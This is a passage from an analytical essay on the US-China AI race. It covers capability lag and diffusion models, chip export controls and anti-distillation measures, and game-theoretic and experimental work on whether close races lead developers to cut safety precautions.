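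Release delays could therefore make the public lag much different from the real one. If American companies started holding every model back for another six months and Chinese progress continued at the same pace, the public lag would vanish even though Chinese companies hadn't caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese progress would slow, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. The real lag would then hold steady or even grow.

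### A constant lag is a growing gap

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. Suppose the leader's time horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months, which is close to estimates from 2026, and the follower is always six months behind. Six months is one and a half doublings, so the leader's horizon is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times the follower's, which is about 5.7 hours.

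| | Leader | Follower | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 16 hours | 5.7 hours | about 10 hours | 2.8 |
| In one year | 128 hours | 45 hours | about 83 hours | 2.8 |
| In two years | 1,024 hours | 362 hours | 662 hours | 2.8 |

If the follower lags by L and capability doubles every D, the leader's capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. That ratio stays the same as long as L and D do, but the difference keeps doubling, as it did between American chips and their Soviet copies. Today the leader's model can do two days' work and the follower's can do most of one day's. In a year, if both L and D hold, the leader's model would do more than three working weeks' work and the follower's a little over one week's. The lag would be the same, but there would be much more work that only the leader's model could do.

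If AI speeds up AI research and the doubling time falls to two months, the same six-month lag makes the leader eight times as capable as the follower, instead of 2.8 times. The leader could pull away even if the lag in months shrank a little. With a six-month lag, the follower would still reach each level of ability six months after the leader, however large the gap in ability between them.

### How long would a follower need to catch up?

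In a passage that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that democracies can slow AI down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects that don't slow down will pull ahead. But a country six months ahead may be able to stop for longer than six months, because a follower learns from the leader and eventually has nothing left to learn once the leader stops. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States. They are less interested in the current lag than in what it would become if American companies slowed down.

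Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts the same division into an equation. If F is the leader's capability and B the follower's, then

dB/dt = a + δ(F − B)

The follower's speed is the sum of its own research, a, and diffusion from the leader, which closes a fraction δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Suppose the gap is 100 units, the follower's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the remaining gap each month. The follower starts out gaining 16.7 units a month, 13.3 of them from diffusion. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but diffusion weakens as the gap closes. After six months, 31 units remain and the follower is gaining only 7.5 a month. It needs about 12 months to catch up, twice its initial lag.

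Gan's full model also lets research speed up as computing power grows and as AI models help with the work. It assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan took both assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the follower's research speed and δ to fit them. With those values, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. This share depends heavily on the assumed lag. In the simple version of the model, with the 12 months unchanged, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

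How quickly a follower catches up depends on how it was keeping pace before the leader stopped. Gan compares several followers that all start six months behind:

| Follower | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 81% | 12 months |
| Does about twice as much research of its own | 61% | 9.1 months |
| Keeps pace entirely by its own research | 0% | 6 months |
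| Has the leader's computing power and no diffusion | 0% | 4.4 months |

The last follower needs less than six months because computing power has grown since the leader made the same progress. This follower gets no help from diffusion, so a rival with equal computing power that also copied the leader would catch up even sooner.

A rough calculation suggests that China is closer to the second row than to the first. 80,000 Hours says the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, so China would work at a quarter of the American speed. The follower works at 27% of the leader's speed in the second row and at 13% in the main scenario. China would therefore need around nine months to catch up if the American frontier stopped advancing. This estimate treats each country as one developer and ignores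 differences in skill, so it could easily be off by some months.

ChinaTalk similarly estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind the United States, about twice the actual lag, if it could not follow the American lead. It compares China to a cyclist who rides behind another to save energy.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead much longer than one that stops. In Gan's equation, the follower never overtakes if the leader progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In his main scenario, keeping that pace takes only about 0.9% of the leader's computing power, whereas a leader at full speed uses half of it on capability research. The leader's safety margin still shrinks as the gap narrows, because the follower would catch up sooner if the leader later had to halt.

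The weakest part of the equation is probably the fixed δ. Raman and colleagues found that developers improve most in the areas where they trail competitors, as the equation would predict, but developers may be putting more of their own effort into those areas. In the equation, a follower also absorbs the same fraction of the gap whatever its resources, and China's long trouble with jet engines makes that hard to believe.

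### What cheaper computing does to a lead

Even without copying, followers would eventually match the leaders' past capabilities because computing gets cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. More developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

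Suppose, with invented figures, that a model costs $100 million to train today and that the cost halves every year. A developer with $25 million can afford to train it in two years. By then, a developer still spending $100 million can train a model that would cost $400 million today. The smaller developer has reached the old capability, but the larger one still has four times as much effective computing power. Big spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else gets them later.

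The access effect is fast. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. The price of using a given ability also falls. On hacking tasks that both models could solve every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

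The performance effect may matter more in a contest between two rivals, since it lets the leader stay ahead, but Schmachtenberger's argument depends more on the access effect, because a follower can do great harm without catching up, as with the copied atomic bomb. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, even though it was six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to prepare, since they can use the leading models first. If the lag stays constant while capabilities keep doubling, defenders will have the same few months to prepare for larger and larger jumps.

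## Can the leader keep its lead by denying rivals chips and access?

A leader can lengthen its lead by holding rivals back as well as by moving faster. The United States restricts Chinese developers' access to the chips they need, and American companies try to stop those developers from learning from American models. In Gan's equation, chip controls should lower a, the speed of the follower's own research, and limits on access to models should lower δ, the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's progress.

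### What the United States withholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but has changed the strictness of its rules several times. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, and introduced case-by-case review. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remained off limits.

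The controls also cover the machines that make chips. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is not allowed to sell them to China.

Until recently, Chinese companies could rent access to advanced chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore imported the chips and sold their computing power to Chinese customers, apparently legally. On 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule against this, which took effect three days later. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

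| What a Chinese company might want | Rule since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Blackwell chips | No exports to China |
| H200 chips | Licence, decided case by case |
| Large amounts of rented computing power abroad | The chip supplier or data centre needs a licence |
| Chips diverted through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Exports of advanced chips to these countries need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers |
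| EUV machines | No exports to China |

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit on rented computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, whereas leading developers use hundreds of thousands. Linked data centres count as one, so a customer can't escape the limit by spreading its work among them. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

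The rule also applies when a data centre trains a model and supplies it to a Chinese company, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose social media posts, according to Mint's *Nvidia chip row*.

The legal basis for restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that its export rules didn't cover the service of providing computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed the extension. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate hasn't passed it.

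### Accounts, hidden reasoning and sanctions

American developers defend against distillation by closing suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by firms from China or other restricted countries.

Closing the accounts used to copy a model does little by itself. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, and that one reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anyone Anthropic catches copying its model loses the account but keeps the answers already collected.

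The US government could penalise copying. In July 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that for covert, industrial-scale distillation, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (The Straits Times). American exporters need a licence to sell to anyone on the Entity List. Just Security recommends listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, then sanctioning the people and resellers involved, and cutting the companies off from the American financial system only if they continue. It warns that Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. The US government wrote a rule in 2025 to cover subsidiaries automatically, but that November it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

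### The case for denial

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for stricter controls. China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap electricity, but not enough chips. With more chips, a developer can run more experiments and find better methods, and as AI models do more of the research, it can also run more of those models. An advantage in chips should therefore grow into an advantage in everything else.

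Anthropic says that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening its chip controls and stopping distillation. A longer lead would leave more room for caution, since Anthropic expects that in a closer race companies would release models before checking them properly and governments would put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

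Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, likewise told a US Senate subcommittee in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that chips and the tools to make them are the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. The word "controllable" matters because Washington can't do much about China's universities or power stations.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Chhabra said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably made about a hundred times as many. Together, those figures would mean that Chinese chips provided around 0.25% as much computing power as American-designed ones, a sixteenth of the share in Anthropic's later essay. The two comparisons cover different years and perhaps different chips, but the gap between them shows how rough such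 estimates are.

### The case against

A country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make them. Once it can make its own, the leader loses a customer and a source of leverage. Meanwhile, some banned chips still get through, because smugglers and middlemen can make a lot of money by evading the controls.

Denying a rival chips and access may also confirm its fears, which is the security dilemma Jervis described. Anthropic wants a large American lead partly to make the world safer, but a Chinese official who reads that America should "lock in" its lead has little reason to see the policy as defensive.

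### Is China building its own supply?

Zhipu's experience supports both sides. The US government put the company on the Entity List in January 2025. When Zhipu released its GLM-5 model in February 2026, it gave subscribers access gradually and said it was short of computing power. But a month earlier, it had announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei chips.

DeepSeek has had more trouble. In 2025 it reportedly tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, ran into repeated failures, and went back to Nvidia for training. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Running a finished model is easier, because it doesn't require thousands of chips to work together for weeks. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper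 Global Times, reports that software for Huawei's chips now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An analyst quoted in the article says Chinese chips can already handle many such tasks.

The chipmaking machines will take China longer to replace. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. ASML took about 18 years to get from a prototype to machines that chipmakers used in commercial production. China can move faster because it knows the method works and has hired people who practised it, but building an EUV machine requires the same kind of tacit knowledge whose absence slowed China's development of jet engines.

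Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chips before the controls. This is true, but because of the controls, Huawei gained Chinese customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Government money could not easily have provided those customers.

Selling China more chips might not reverse this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that, according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s since the United States allowed sales because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is probably many years behind. If Beijing will pursue independence whether or not Washington sells it chips, much of the controls' supposed downside disappears.

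### How much gets through?

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power by renting it abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports this forecast and adds that the new rule's effect depends on enforcement.

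Some of the suspected smuggling is on a very large scale. In one case, middlemen allegedly sent China $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered equipment, including servers made by the American company Super Micro. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, since 2024. They suspect it of smuggling some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies.

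Many more chips had official approval. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Bessent's remark about orders suggests that many of these may never have arrived. But in October a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist.

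According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony, Nvidia also asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the Commerce Department's proposed conditions for the sales, then passed on their views. The leading side includes both a government that wants to withhold chips and a company that wants to sell them.

### CoCom and the McMahon Act

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell freely to communist countries. Any member could veto a change to the lists, and each member enforced the lists itself.

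A lapse by any one member could undermine CoCom's export controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied equipment that let the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. The companies described the machines in export papers as simpler models, and Western governments found out years later, after an employee of a trading company reported the sale.

The Soviet Union nevertheless stayed about five years behind in chips. CoCom probably helped keep it behind by making good manufacturing equipment hard to get, but so did the Soviet policy of copying chips one for one. Today's controls have an advantage over CoCom because far fewer companies make what the rival needs. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, so it depends less on its allies' agreement.

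The McMahon Act of 1946 is a warning that even an ally denied access to a technology may build it independently. The Act barred the US government from sharing secret atomic information with any other country, including Britain, whose scientists had worked on the bomb and whose leaders had a wartime promise of further cooperation. In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952.

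The Act delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive, but did not prevent it. British ministers also wanted a bomb for status and independence, so they might have built one even if the Americans had kept cooperating. The Soviet Union had already obtained the American design from Klaus Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress changed the law and the two countries resumed cooperation.

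### What denial does to the lag

Gan's equation gives a rough idea of how much chip controls could lengthen the lag. If the leader advances at a steady speed v, the gap G settles where the follower moves equally fast, so v = a + δG, or

G = (v − a)/δ

In Gan's comparison, the follower that seemed closest to China gets 61% of its progress from diffusion. If the new rule ended all overseas rental and smuggling, and so removed about 40% of this follower's computing power, its own research would slow by about 23%, given Gan's assumption about how research speed depends on computing power. Its lag would grow from six months to just under seven. Halving the rate of diffusion would double the lag from six months to a year.

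Even if this follower did no research of its own, it would be only about ten months behind. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would therefore require much less diffusion. Stopping distillation might not be enough, because Chinese developers would still learn from published papers and researchers who change jobs.

The equation probably understates the effect of chips, though, because a follower with fewer chips would also absorb less of what the leader knows. Zhipu's difficulties also show that a company can have a good model and still be unable to serve it to all its customers.

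### What denial does to cooperation

Anthropic expects talks on AI safety to go best when the United States is far ahead. But a large lead could instead make talks harder, because a government that believes its rival wants to keep it behind may refuse any agreement that would make the gap permanent.

So far, controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). But Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that same week and, by China's account, promised more cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans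 On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes the meeting as unusually warm. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions.

These promises require little of either government, and neither has explained how anyone would verify the one on military AI. China can agree to them more easily than it can accept a limit on its best models while the United States restricts its access to chips. The Cold War is somewhat encouraging, since Washington and Moscow signed major arms treaties in 1972 and 1987 while CoCom was restricting exports to the Soviet bloc.

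China can also withhold materials. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for chip controls. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which chipmakers refine for semiconductors. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* reports that China suspended the ban in November 2025 and, despite the new American rule, has extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. A researcher at China's Commerce Ministry said Beijing was being patient and still had many options.

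Washington has also made concessions to keep the peace. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

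## Does a close rival make developers less careful?

Anthropic wants a long American lead partly because it expects developers in a close race to release models before checking them properly. Schmachtenberger expects any developer in a hurry to skip safety work. Economists and political scientists have modeled the conditions under which a close rival makes a developer careless, but there is much less evidence about how people and companies actually behave.

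### How much safety a lead can buy

The best-known model comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

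score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets 0. Enmity, e, is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower has two options:

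- It can let the leader win, which gives it an expected payoff of (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake. Because it starts D behind, its own safety has to be lower than the leader's by slightly more than D, so its expected payoff is just under s − D.

Overtaking pays when s − D > (1 − e)s. This simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most D/e before the follower prefers to cut its own safety and overtake. Choosing less than that would only add risk, so the leader settles at

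s = D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and disaster has a probability of 80%. With the same lead and e = 0.25, its safety is 0.8 and the probability falls to 20%. Other combinations give these probabilities of disaster:

| Leader's advantage D | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
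| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

So a follower that catches up makes the leader less safe, and so does hostility between them. Copying therefore reduces safety whatever the follower does with the technology, because it forces the leader to hurry. Chip controls may lengthen the lead, but if they raise D by half and make the rival resentful enough to raise e by half, then under the formula the leader is no safer than before.

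More teams also raise the risk of disaster, because the two most capable teams are then likely to be closer together. If e = 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

Enmity (e) measures how much a team loses by coming second, so even two friendly companies can have a high e if the winner takes the whole market. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a remedy in which every company promises to give away part of any enormous profits. If the companies promise half to causes they value 80% as much as their own profits, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28. With D = 0.2, the probability of disaster then drops from 60% to 28%, even though no company has become more capable or better informed. The remedy works only if the companies believe that the winner will pay,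 and a company with that much money might be hard to hold to its promise.

### What if luck matters?

In the top row of the table, two evenly matched teams take no precautions at all, even if they hardly mind losing to each other. This result is hard to believe. It happens because the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, so a team always gains by being slightly less careful than the other.

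Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model, a team whose score is higher by g wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m = 1 and 98% of the time if m = 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, and the follower's safety approaches 1 − e times the leader's. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.6. The two teams then have the same score, so the leader can't be any more careful without losing.

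When a race's decisiveness, m, is close to zero, cutting corners hardly improves anyone's chances of winning, and nobody does it. Risk is generally higher in more decisive races. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. Training a larger AI model by a familiar method seems closer to the second case.

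They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were confident that a bomb was possible, and they put speed ahead of safety. But by then both countries were also at war with Germany, which would explain the secrecy and hurry even if decisiveness had not changed.

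Fear of a German bomb helps explain why the Americans started the Manhattan Project and put speed first, since they did not know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. The project did not simply skip safety work. When the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, his colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, though some of the worry lasted until the first test in 1945. Germany had surrendered by then, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to test.

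### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1). The probability of disaster is 25% if neither team knows either capability, 50% if each knows only its own, and 52% if each knows both. A team that knows neither capability can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only risk disaster in a race it would have won anyway.

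Emery-Xu and colleagues qualify this. Teams that learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are close and cut their precautions drastically, or that they are far apart and compete less hard. In an example with e = 0.9, publishing both teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous than keeping them private if decisiveness is above about 6, and safer if it is below that.

Historical examples show that both public achievements and secrecy can make a race worse. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States, which had not made speed a priority, hurried and had a satellite in orbit four months later. The two rivals were close, and a public achievement made them race harder. During the supposed missile gap, secrecy was harmful because the Americans could not see that they were ahead.

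AI developers today know a good deal about each other's released models, since outside evaluators publish scores within weeks. They know less about unreleased models and almost nothing about how much safety work a rival has skipped. If the theoretical models of races are right, publishing evidence of a large lead should calm a race, while evidence of a tie could make it worse. A rival's hidden progress may also make it harder to stick to a slow pace, as Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find in a 2026 model.

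### The follower that is almost close enough

In the Armstrong model, each team makes one choice, and then the race is over. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask instead when states use a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. A state can wait and learn more, but its rival may not wait.

In this setting, a close race can be safer. A bitter rival that is a little behind, and capable enough to win by taking a risk, may use a technology that it doesn't yet understand. If it draws level, it has a fair chance of winning without that risk and can wait, so the shared risk falls. But if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so danger rises as the gap closes, as in the simpler model.

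This complicates the case for denying chips to a rival. The rival may give up if the policy leaves it hopelessly behind, but the policy may be worse than doing nothing if the rival ends up only slightly behind and angry. China does not look hopelessly behind, since it trails by about six months and is building its own chip industry.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster if it makes a dangerous technology only partly safer. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most powerful version of a weapon has a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker version has a 5% chance, so both sides use the weaker one. If researchers then cut the powerful version's risk to 15%, both sides may decide that it is safe enough to use, which would triple the risk they run from 5% to 15%. Further research could eventually bring that risk below 5%.

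Two other assumptions in the Armstrong model make the race look safer than it may be. The first is that only the winner can cause a disaster, though a loser's failed experiment could also cause one. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let both sides contribute to the danger, both take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. The second assumption is that the players calculate perfectly. Bova and colleagues report that Anh Han and colleagues instead modeled companies that learn from each other's success, and found that without outside incentives these companies still often ignored safety norms to get ahead.

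### Prizes and shared danger

Companies may race because they want to win or because much of the harm would fall on other people. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the two motives. It models the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies decides how much computing power to use to make its models more capable. Going faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. A catastrophe would destroy what all three companies have at stake, but each company takes into account only its own share of the danger it creates.

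In Gan's model, the racing companies finish in 18 months. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison between racing and the common rule is more informative than either probability alone.

Most of the gap in catastrophe probability comes from the contest. If Gan removes the prize first and the failure to count shared harm second, removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap. That share depends on the order, and when he averages over both orders, the prize accounts for 65%. The average is 44% if he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe.

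These shares depend heavily on Gan's starting assumption that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. He sets the strength of the contest at whatever value would make them do so, after accounting for his other two reasons for speed, impatience and unshared harm. If real companies also hurry because their investors are impatient or because they don't believe in the danger, the model will count that haste as an effect of the prize for winning too.

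Gan concludes that if every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule because there would be no prize left to win. In the Armstrong model, by contrast, one team still takes the prize when capabilities are equal, so a follower that draws level leaves the leader no room for safety. Today's copying is partial and delayed, and Gan himself notes that real open releases come late, leave out some of the research and reach foreign rivals. A leader that is copied after several months has had that time to win customers, so it still has a reason to hurry and also has a rival close behind.

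In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider a different pressure: companies have limited resources, so whatever they spend on speed they can't spend on safety. They find that when the same total is divided among more companies, more of it goes to speed and the AI is more likely to cause catastrophe when it arrives. They also identify a critical market size, above which companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This is an extreme form of Schmachtenberger's trap, because even the winner can expect to be worse off for having won.

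### How much speed does safety cost?

All of these models assume that safety slows a developer down, and whether a given lead is large or small depends on how much. In the Armstrong model, complete safety lowers a developer's score by one unit, so D is the lead as a fraction of the score lost to complete safety.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks safety rules would cost American AI developers very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers proposed American laws that would make large developers publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can hack vital infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He estimates that such tests would cost around $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a very large model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise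 this to about 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. If the United States can train a model 10 times as large as China's best, the rules would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

Alexander says a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. On that scale, losing 2% of it would shorten the lead by three to six days. He compares this with selling China advanced chips, which on one estimate would cut the American advantage to about twofold. He also doubts that safety rules would slow the United States relative to China at all. Better data-centre security keeps Chinese spies out as well as dangerous models in, and devices that report a chip's location would make smuggling harder.

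His estimate is persuasive for the rules he considers, but most of them only require companies to test and report. Requiring a company to wait until it can make a dangerous model safe could cause a far longer delay. In Gan's model, a company that halves its research share arrives about four months later, and the common rule takes 51 months longer than the race.

The two kinds of safety give very different values of D. If the leader is six months ahead and complete safety takes a week, D is 26, and the leader can be as careful as it likes. If safety takes Gan's 51 months, D is only about 0.12, and with e = 0.5 the probability of disaster is about three in four. This is a crude combination of two models, but it shows how Alexander could be right that today's rules cause little delay while Anthropic is right that a short lead leaves little room for caution. How much room the leader has depends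 on how hard powerful AI turns out to be to make safe.

### Does falling behind make people reckless?

Few researchers have tested any of this on people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

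A winner that had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback that wiped out all its earnings from the game. The chance of this was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The game gives a large reward for a small lead. Suppose it lasts nine rounds, the average length, and the maximum risk is 90%. Two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins by half a step and has an expected score of about 99 points, after accounting for a 10% chance of losing everything.

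Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play. Both predictions failed. Players chose unsafe development 56.4% of the time at 90% risk and 55.8% at 60%, and appetite for risk did not predict unsafe play.

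The 10% group, added later, chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the groups took part at different times and had different mixes of nationalities. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to follow a rival's unsafe move with one of their own. In one model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. But two players who are both inclined to take risks will seem to be responding to each other even if they aren't. In a model that accounted for this by allowing each pair its own general tendency towards unsafe play, the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance.

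The evidence for the claim in the experiment's title is weaker. In one version of the analysis, players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but only if both players had just played safe, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). The effect was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round move (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, but not significantly so. One difficulty is that unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders are often the players who were already more willing to take risks.

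The experiment also can't show whether having a rival makes people less careful, because everyone had one, and no player's recklessness endangered the other. But the results suggest that carelessness may spread from one competitor to another, which fits Schmachtenberger's account of a trap better than the idea that a few unusually reckless people cause the trouble.

### What AI companies did in 2026

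Companies have a great deal more to lose than £2, and in 2026 their conduct pointed both ways.

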